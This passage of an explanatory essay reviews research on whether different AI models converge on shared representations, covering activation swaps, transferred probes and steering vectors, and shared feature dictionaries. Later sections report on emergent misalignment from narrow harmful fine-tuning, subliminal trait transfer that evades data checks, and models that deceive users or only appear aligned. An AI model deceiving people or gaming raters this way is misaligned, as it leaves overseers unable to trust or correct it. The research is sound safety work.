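Reusing a method on a new model saves the least work, because researchers have to collect labels and fit the tool again. Reusing an artefact saves the most, but its success is evidence of convergence only if the map between the two models is simple. A large network used as the map could learn to recognise sentiment itself and pass the answer to the second model. The recent experiments therefore mostly use rotations or other linear maps.

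### Swapping France for Germany

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's activations in place of its own. It studied factual recall, which in these models works roughly like a lookup. When a prompt mentions France, the early and middle layers build a "key" at the last token of the country's name. Later layers use this key to retrieve a fact, such as the capital.

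The experiment has three steps:

1. **Extract.** Give the first model, the donor, a prompt about France and record its hidden state (the activations at one layer for one token) at the word "France".
2. **Map.** Convert this state using a rotation and one overall scale. A direct formula gives both, using fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall.
3. **Swap.** Give the second model, the recipient, the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Replace its state at "Germany" with the converted one and see whether it answers "Paris".

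In symbols, if z_A is the donor's state and μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average states, the converted state is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

R is the rotation that brings the two models' states for the same facts as close together as possible, and s matches their overall spread. For example, suppose the donor's state for France is (3, 1) and its average state is (2, 1). The difference is (1, 0). If R is a quarter turn and s is 2, the difference becomes (0, 2). Adding this to the recipient's average of (5, 5) gives (5, 7).

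Cheng and colleagues tried this on 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and the researchers tested the map on subjects they hadn't used to fit it.

The median success rate was 41%. When the researchers instead inserted the recipient's own state for France, the median was 55%, so the conversion reached about three quarters of the success rate possible with this kind of swap. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible maps rarely helped. A small trained network beat the rotation in only one of the 20 pairs and did significantly worse in 11.

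The conversions also work in sequence. Converting from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of converting directly. If each pair of models had something different in common, errors should build up along the way, so this result suggests that the models share one arrangement, at least for these facts. Working in sequence also means that 12 models could be connected with 11 maps to a common reference model, instead of 66 maps between all the pairs.

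The researchers reduced each hidden state from thousands of numbers to 256 by keeping only the top principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. A rotation between the reduced states kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. This is good evidence that the shared structure is relatively compact, although the lost accuracy shows that directions with less variation matter too.

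A converted state from the donor sometimes helped the recipient more than the recipient's own state did. Conversion recovered 18% of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores in its weights but fails to recall. They suggest that recall can fail because the model builds a poor key for looking up the fact. This explanation requires the donor's state to carry only the subject. If it also carried the answer, the recipient would be repeating the donor's answer instead of retrieving its own stored fact.

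### Why a swap is better evidence than a score

Similarity scores compare activations without checking how the rest of the network uses them. Two models could place France near Spain and far from Japan for reasons that play no part in answering questions about capitals. In a swap, the recipient model's later layers have to use the converted activations. If those layers produce "Paris", the activations must contain the information they use to answer, in a form they can process, and a probe can't establish that.

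The test is also narrower than a similarity score. The recipient's own later layers get from France to Paris, so the donor only has to supply the identity of the subject. A country's name refers to one particular thing, and the main test used only facts that both models could already recall. Two models might represent the country in a prompt in similar ways and still represent honesty or danger quite differently. Researchers have to test tools for such concepts directly to find out whether they carry over.

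### Carrying probes and steering vectors

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried over three tools between 11 assistant models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters: a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests, a direction that scores whether an answer is correct, and a sentiment probe. For each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a linear map on unlabeled prompts and used it to convert the tools.

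They measured success by recovery, which is the improvement from the converted tool divided by the improvement from the second model's own tool. For example, if the second model picks the right answer 50% of the time without a tool, 80% with its own tool and 74% with the converted one, the recovery is 24/30, or 80%.

The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. In this table, ARC is a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong:

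| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematical word problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

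The best converted probes were just as good as the second model's own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Model size made little difference once the map had suitable prompts, and a vector from a 1-billion-parameter model worked fully in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to low coverage, meaning that the map can carry over only part of a tool's length. Suppose a tool is the vector (3, 4), but the prompts used to fit the map vary only in the first number. The map can't learn where changes in the second number should go, so it carries over only the 3. The tool's length is 5, so its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery rose and fell with a score of this kind, which researchers can calculate without labels.

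Coverage depends on the format of the text as well as its topic. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%, because the tool is applied to a question together with a possible answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. This mismatch could explain why some earlier transfers failed, and it means a failed transfer is weak evidence that two models represent something differently.

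It also limits what the successes show. To cover the part of the space where a tool works, researchers need prompts in which the relevant property varies. For sentiment, they can easily collect good and bad reviews, but for a feature nobody understands, they wouldn't know which prompts to choose. Converting the refusal vector saves little work, because researchers could rebuild it in the second model from the same prompts. Converting the correctness tool is more useful, because the converted tool works better than anything they could build in the second model without labels.

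### Detecting a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept well may not be the best one for steering a model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses in three assistant models from different families. In every model, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering, for both truthfulness and sentiment.

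Steering vectors and probes also need different conversions. Suppose a number in model B is always twice the corresponding number in model A. A steering vector that adds 1 in model A has to add 2 in model B to have the same effect. A probe that multiplies the number by 1 in model A has to multiply it by one half in model B to give the same score. If the two models' representations differ only by a rotation, the same conversion works for both.

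Using the right conversion for probes and for steering, Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Steering kept a smaller share of its effect than probes did in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria. The researchers had also fitted their maps on neutral text, which may not have covered the steering directions well, so the models may agree more closely on how to change these concepts than the figures suggest.

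An earlier test of steering was inconclusive. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that in Ayushi Agarwal's study of 20 model pairs, converted vectors had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model's own vectors. But the baseline rate was 65.7%, so there was little effect to transfer, and the advantage of the converted vectors wasn't statistically significant.

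Murphy and Brostow also checked the side effects of steering, which are harder to reproduce by luck. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than "carburetor". They fitted a rotation between each pair of language models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer steering vectors for 300 other words from the first model to the second. In late layers, the side effects of the transferred vectors had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the second model's own vectors. The best linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, reached 0.78. Stretching therefore helped a little here, unlike in most of the factual swaps.

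The effect was much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without text. Rotated vectors pushed each kind of model towards the intended object, but only 20–23% as strongly as the model's own vectors. About two thirds of the effect also applied to closely related objects. A vector for one breed of dog would therefore mostly push a classifier towards dogs in general, which fits the earlier finding that images and text share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

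DINOv2 is an exception that matters for the PRH. Its activations align with those of language models. But when Murphy and Brostow attached simple classifiers to it and compared the directions that affect the classifiers' output, DINOv2's directions matched those of language models less closely than a partly randomised network's did. Alignment between activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the same steering vectors will work in both models.

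### Matching features and sharing a dictionary

Reusing a sparse autoencoder on another model could save more work than reusing a single probe or steering vector, because one autoencoder may contain thousands of features that researchers have labelled. Researchers can train a separate autoencoder on each model and pair up the features that respond to the same text, but if the features don't match, either the models or the autoencoders could be responsible. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites evidence that even identically trained autoencoders learn different features. For instance, one might have a single feature for punctuation, while another has separate features for commas and full stops.

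This fits poorly with Wentworth's view that minds choose from a common set of distinct concepts. The paper also cites work that compared dictionaries of different sizes and found no canonical units, that is, no single correct way to divide activations into features. The autoencoders may be at fault. But rotations between models don't help either, because they don't determine which axes count as concepts.

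Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, instead of training separate dictionaries and matching their features afterwards. Each model has its own way of converting activations into the shared features and back. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. The activity of its features was 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as that of features matched afterwards.

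Many labels carried over as well. The researchers gave each label a clarity score from 0 to 1, which measures how reliably text that fits the label activates the feature. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four. But only about 17% of labels scored that high in any model, so most of the dictionary lacked a clear description.

The agreement was weaker for what the features do. The researchers scored how strongly each feature was tied to particular inputs and how it affected the output. These scores correlated only moderately between models, at 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. The training also rewarded the models for using the same features, so some of the agreement came from the training itself. The best check was to freeze the dictionary and add a model from an unrelated company. The frozen dictionary explained the new model's activations about as well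 as that model's own dictionary did. But the new model's converter had learned to choose the same features as the original models, so the test wasn't fully independent.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, converted four models' activations into a common space, then trained an autoencoder on them without labelling which model each activation came from. For each pair of models, they compared the 32 features most active on the same text. Roughly 24 of the 32 were the same (an overlap of about 0.6, counted as shared features divided by all the features on either list). The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the autoencoder. One feature responded to numbers such as "three", and another to nationalities.

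Most of this evidence comes from models with similar designs. Cardenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared models that read only earlier words with models that read the whole text at once. This difference in design predicted the similarity of their middle layers, as measured by CKA, better than their developer or training data did. Results from a nearest-neighbour measure were inconclusive. Tools may be harder to transfer between these designs than between the closely related models used in most transfer experiments.

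### Translating without matched examples

The maps described so far rely on matched activations, obtained by giving both models the same prompts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They translated text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage, between models using a collection from each, without knowing which vectors represented similar passages.

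This is possible if the collections have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. Suppose three passages form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in both models. Someone who sees only the two triangles can match the corners by their distances. If the triangles were equilateral, the distances wouldn't show which corners match. Jha and colleagues trained networks to translate each collection into a common space and out again. The translated vectors had to be hard to tell apart from real ones, and translating them back had to recover the originals. On passages not used in training, the translations often pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own embeddings.

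This is stronger evidence for the PRH than a transfer based on matched prompts, because the match has to come from the shape of each collection. It also creates a security risk, since someone who obtains a database of embeddings may be able to translate them and learn about the original documents. But embedding models learn from similar text for similar purposes, so the contingent view would also predict the result. Activations inside language models may be harder to match. In *Plato's Key*, Wasserstein Procrustes, a method normally used when the matches are unknown, did significantly worse than the ordinary rotation in 16 of 20 pairs.

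### A trait that passes only between relatives

Models can also have structure that carries over only to closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. This generally happened only when the two models shared a base model or had closely matched ones.

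This happens because the two models start with the same weights. When developers give the first model its preference, they change many of its weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same original weights can learn to imitate those numbers through similar weight changes, which also give it the preference, whereas a student with different original weights would learn to imitate them through other changes. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of this for one small step of training.

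The result doesn't contradict the experiments with maps, because nobody converted anything between the models. Two unrelated models could both represent owls, and a steering vector for owls might work in both. But the numbers carry the preference through details of the weights that unrelated models don't share. A safety team that checked training data by its effect on an unrelated model could therefore miss a trait that the data would pass on to a related model.

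### A label is only as good as its source

Mapping a human label from one model to another doesn't test whether the label is right. The image models described earlier identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A "fish" probe built for such a model might actually detect fingers. A perfect map would then give researchers a probe in the second model that also detects fingers but is still labeled "fish".

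High recovery wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Armstrong and colleagues compare each converted tool with one built for the second model from the same kind of labelled examples. If people are holding the fish in all of those photographs, both probes will detect fingers and their outputs will match almost perfectly. To find the error, researchers would have to test the original probe at least once on fish in the sea and on hands without fish. Ideally they would repeat the test in each new model, since a second model might separate fish from fingers differently.

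For the NAH, successful transfer mainly supports the claim of convergence. It also eases the worry that a translation between two minds' variables might exist but be impossible to find. Researchers have found such translations for facts, sentiment and the correctness of answers, using simple maps and modest amounts of data. The experiments don't establish that these variables are natural latents, however, because none of them tested for mediation or redundancy.

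Transfer also cannot establish human-compatibility when the tools start from human concepts. Armstrong and colleagues chose sentiment and correctness before looking inside any model, so their success doesn't indicate what share of the models' other features people would recognise. The models had also learned from text that people wrote, which could lead them to represent sentiment whether or not it is a natural abstraction. A more informative experiment would find features without using labels, transfer them to models trained on different kinds of data, and only then ask people what the features mean.

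## Whether agreement extends to reasoning and values

A sentiment probe that works on two models shows that both represent sentiment, but not that they draw the same conclusions from it or that either is trying to make people happy. Similarly, two chess players can see the same position but plan different moves or have different goals, since one may be trying to lose.

This suggests a deflationary reading of convergence, in which the measurements are accurate but show only that models share what they need to perform well, such as a way to tell France from Germany. On this reading, the measurements don't show how models reason or what they pursue.

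### Agreement on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested the claim about reasoning by giving 800 problems to language models from eight families. The problems came from GSM8K, HellaSwag, ARC and TruthfulQA, with 200 from each. Fourteen of the models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two more, with 70 and 72 billion, served as a check on larger systems.

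For each problem, the researchers recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared these activations using CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and averaged the scores over the 91 pairs of smaller models. They asked whether models were more alike on problems they solved, whether the similarity lasted into later layers, and whether the shared information affected the models' answers. They didn't compare the steps by which models reached those answers.

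Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems they tended to get wrong than on problems they tended to get right. One would expect the opposite if models converge because they represent the world correctly. CKA averaged 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). Adding the two largest models barely changed the gap in CKA. Pairs of models were also more alike on problems that both got wrong (0.959) than on problems that both got right (0.897).

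The pattern varied a good deal between subjects:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC (science) | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | +0.007 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.122 |

The average of these four gaps is 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together, so some of the overall gap may come from the mix of subjects. For example, if the hard problems are more evenly split between science and mathematics, models can get a high score on them just by distinguishing the two subjects.

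Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but it predicts that formal logic should behave like mathematics.

Chance also inflates CKA more on sets this small. Two models that represented each of 201 problems with 4,096 random numbers would score about 0.95. This affects the neighbour score less, so the greater similarity on hard problems is probably real for at least some subjects.

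To explain the agreement on hard problems, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much weight each earlier token gets. In six models, the weights were more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. If every model takes a rough average of the whole prompt when it can't find the relevant part, their activations will look alike. The agreement would then be a sign of that shared failure. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and prompt length could explain part of it. Entropy, which measures how spread out the weights are, is 6.6 bits when they are spread evenly over 100 tokens and 8.6 bits when they are spread evenly over 400.

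### Agreement before and after the decision

Usama and Chang then split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode their inputs in similar ways but produce their answers differently, so interpretability findings about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to carry over from one model to another.

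That conclusion is too strong. A probe may detect that a problem is hard long before the model settles on an answer, so the line doesn't necessarily mark a decision. The low figure is also difficult to reconcile with their average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Murphy and Brostow's steering vectors did transfer in late layers.

In the last part of the study, the researchers tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's successes also predicted another's with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers then removed the probe's directions from the models' activations. This changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on the larger set of easy problems. The researchers call the shared information epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the models' processing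 without affecting the result.

This is a fair description of the information they tested, but an advantage of three percentage points suggests that the models shared little of it. There is also little reason to expect that information to determine answers, since someone who forgets that a crossword clue is supposed to be difficult will usually still give the same answer. The factual swaps by Cheng and colleagues show that models do use some of what they share.

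### The untrained baseline

Surprisingly, pairs of untrained networks with random weights were more similar than pairs of trained ones. The untrained pairs had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained pairs, and a neighbour score of 0.592, compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that any remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data.

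The baseline shows that networks can score high without learning, because even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs. If two prompts share most of their words, many untrained networks will place them close together without representing what any of the words mean. A CKA of 0.8 between two language models is therefore poor evidence for the PRH unless untrained versions of the same models score much lower.

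However, the baseline doesn't show how much of the trained models' agreement comes from learning. Suppose that each prompt has a length, a topic, a tone and a format, that each property takes the value 1 or −1, and that all four are unrelated:

| | Network A represents | Network B represents | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Length | Length | 1 |
| After training | Topic and tone | Topic and format | 0.5 |

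Training halves the score, but both networks have learned to represent the topic, which their architecture did not give them. We can't subtract the score before training from the score after it, because they measure agreement about different things. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help. If the trained networks' agreement were left over from their architecture, the CKA between trained and untrained networks should be high, but in this example it is zero.

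Another baseline, the CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, probably arose because every prompt ended with the same token. This layer turns each token into a vector before any other processing, so it would have given every problem the same vector, leaving no differences to compare. The researchers attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies and take it as evidence that similarity emerges through learning. But even unrelated random vectors would score well above zero on 800 problems, and untrained networks reach 0.864 without learning anything.

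All of these models read the same text, so shared words could raise their scores. Shared words can't explain agreement between vision and language models, which is the PRH's main evidence. In Mahner and colleagues' study of vision models, which corrected for chance, untrained networks scored close to zero. The baseline is a serious problem for uncorrected CKA between language models, but other comparisons need their own baselines.

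### Caring about what people care about

Similar questions arise about values, a word that can refer to three different things. An AI system in a hospital may represent something people care about, such as whether a patient is in pain. It may also have a concept of human values, including how patients weigh pain relief against staying alert. Finally, it may be motivated by those values and act to give patients what they would want. A system can have the first two without the third, just as a torturer needs the concept of pain and a swindler does better by understanding what the victim values.

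The NAH concerns what a system can represent, not what it wants, but Wentworth saw a way it could help with motivation. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asked whether ordinary training methods alone might produce an aligned AI.

Wentworth starts by imagining a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It contains all the information about their values, since it predicts all of their behaviour, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. But neural networks often represent a tree with a single neuron or direction, which researchers can find. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and he hopes that a network trained to predict the world will represent human values in a similarly simple way. He doesn't think the haphazard evolution of human values rules this out, since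 trees evolved haphazardly too. He expects values to be one component of the concept of a human, much as a branching pattern is one component of the concept of a tree.

Developers would then train the system further on data about what people want. Any such data is flawed. For instance, people who rate the system's answers will approve of some convincing mistakes. The system could learn either to give people what they want or to give answers that raters approve. Wentworth hopes that it will already have a simple representation of human values, and will use it because it fits the ratings well.

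This requires luck, because the ratings have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits. Suppose a model of human values predicts 90% of ratings, and a model of the raters, which includes their weakness for confident answers, predicts 95%. The system may not be able to tell which model is better from a few dozen ratings, but it can from a million. Wentworth accepts that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

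He gave about a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system would have a simple representation of human values. If they did, he thought further training had a 10–20% chance of making a system act on those values, so the whole path has about a 10% chance of working in the short term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted.

Wentworth later clarified that the 70% referred to the NAH together with a narrower claim, that the inputs to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions. He raised the figure to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ much between distant cultures. The higher figure is therefore not a measure of his confidence that AI will understand human values, let alone share them. The step from representing values to acting on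 them was always the weakest part of his argument. A clear concept of what people want would also help a system deceive them.

### A natural abstraction of goodness

Some people now believe that AI models have learned what goodness is, and cite Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as one example. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* reports the view of Janus, a close observer of language models, that Claude 3 Opus is far more aligned than any target Anthropic explicitly set. The model's admirers infer that training can find a general, and perhaps natural, abstraction of good.

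*Dialogue*, an unedited written debate, sets out the case for and against. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals identifies the speakers as davidad, an AI safety researcher, and Gabriel Alfour. Davidad claims that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping a natural abstraction of good. He thinks the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent.

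Davidad agrees that the models often deceive their users, and he doesn't claim that they reliably behave well. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. He says such a student makes different mistakes from one who has only memorised the rules, and improves faster with practice.

Alfour replies that no human or machine has found a natural abstraction of good. Finding one should help settle questions about abortion, embryo selection or what makes one constitution better than another. Instead, models give contradictory answers depending on how people phrase the question. If morality were like calculus, he argues, it would have whole classes of solved problems and an agreed definition. Davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

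Alfour's best objection is to davidad's evidence. Davidad's confidence comes largely from long conversations with language models, and he thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't detect the change at all. Alfour argues that such conversations reshape a person's associations and sense of what is plausible, and that models tend to amplify the user's ideas. Davidad could still be right, but other people therefore have little reason to rely on his impressions. He has at least made a prediction, that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032.

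*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a different worry about the optimistic reading. The essay allows that Claude 3 Opus may be genuinely good, but the model's concept of goodness may match the human one only under the conditions that produced it. Strong optimisation could then lead to cases where the two concepts differ, as adversarial images do with visual concepts. Suppose a system's concept agrees with ours about 999 of 1,000 plans, but the system mistakenly rates the remaining plan, which is harmful, as the best. If it picked a plan at random, it would choose the harmful one 0.1% of the time. If it always picks the plan it rates highest, it will choose the harmful one every time.

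The author is therefore wary of further reinforcement learning and of handing decisions over to AI. If the concept is natural, however, handing them over looks safer, and refusing may even be risky, since people could retrain a good system to serve narrower goals. The author doesn't know whether the concept is natural.

Commenters on the essay questioned whether goodness could be natural. One argued that human moral instincts evolved in intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, different human cultures would share ideas of good, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not share them. Another replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have concepts of complete selfishness and complete selflessness even though they are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless.

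The objection about evolution is a convincing reason to doubt that every intelligent species would arrive at human morality. It matters less for language models, which learn by predicting what people write. A model needs some concept of what people call good to predict them, however that concept arose. One commenter who doubts that goodness is natural in general allowed that it might be natural for a system trying to predict humans. Learning to predict people would give a model a concept of human morality, but not a reason to act on it.

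### Emergent misalignment

Davidad also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. Jan Betley and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later work got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. This broad effect may mean that models represent good and bad behaviour in general, and that the training shifts them from one to the other. Davidad suggests that good behaviour should spread in the same way.

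Anna Soligo and colleagues found some support for a shared mechanism. They computed a direction from the difference between a model's average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Models trained on different harmful datasets had similar directions, and removing one model's direction could reduce misalignment in another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well. They trained three copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each by how far they moved activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, even one such head would be very unlikely. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model:

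| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, although the test used only nine prompts. But all three copies started with the same weights, so they could easily have changed in the same places. The experiment can't show that unrelated models share the mechanism.

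Even copies of one model may not share a single direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, varied both the subject and the format of the training data. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo, the average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46.

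They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any removal. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both models had switched from good to evil along the same direction, removing the insecure-code model's direction should also have lowered the rate. The two directions may also have captured differences in style, and a shared moral direction may exist that this method can't isolate.

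Li and colleagues propose instead that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers from the trained model. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result. Still, models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so emergent misalignment doesn't seem to be the same as adopting an evil character.

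The results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fall in between. Misalignment spread widely, but it depended more on the task than on the topic. A model trained to be a bad tutor tutored worse in other subjects than a model trained to give bad critiques did. Retraining on good behaviour in one task also reduced misalignment in others, as davidad would expect. But these models had behaved well before the bad training, and returning to earlier behaviour may be easier than learning what is good.

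The evidence is weakest between unrelated models, where it would matter most for either hypothesis. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) converted misalignment directions between four model families. The converted directions reduced one unwanted behaviour by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions of the same size worked about as well, which suggests that almost any disturbance of that size would have reduced it.

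### What each side should predict

Davidad's view and the contingent view make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run now:

| Experiment | If models share a natural concept of goodness | If the concept depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare misalignment directions from advice and from code | Similar directions | Similar directions only for similar data |
| Convert a direction to an unrelated model | It works much better than a random direction | It works no better, unless the models had similar training |
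| Train a model to behave well in one narrow task | Better conduct even in unfamiliar situations | Better conduct mainly in similar tasks |
| Search hard for the plan a model rates as best | People still approve of the plan | People approve less as the search gets harder |

Existing results on the first two favour the contingent view, though better ways of finding directions could change that. The fourth experiment would be most informative because it would test whether the concept holds up under the kind of pressure a powerful system would put on it.

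Someone who holds the deflationary reading could accept either column, since a system could have a perfect concept of goodness without being motivated to act on it. If davidad is right that emergent misalignment works through a general concept of good and bad, a little training can make a model with that concept behave badly. To test motivation, researchers would need situations in which a model can correctly judge what is good but gets a higher reward for doing something else.
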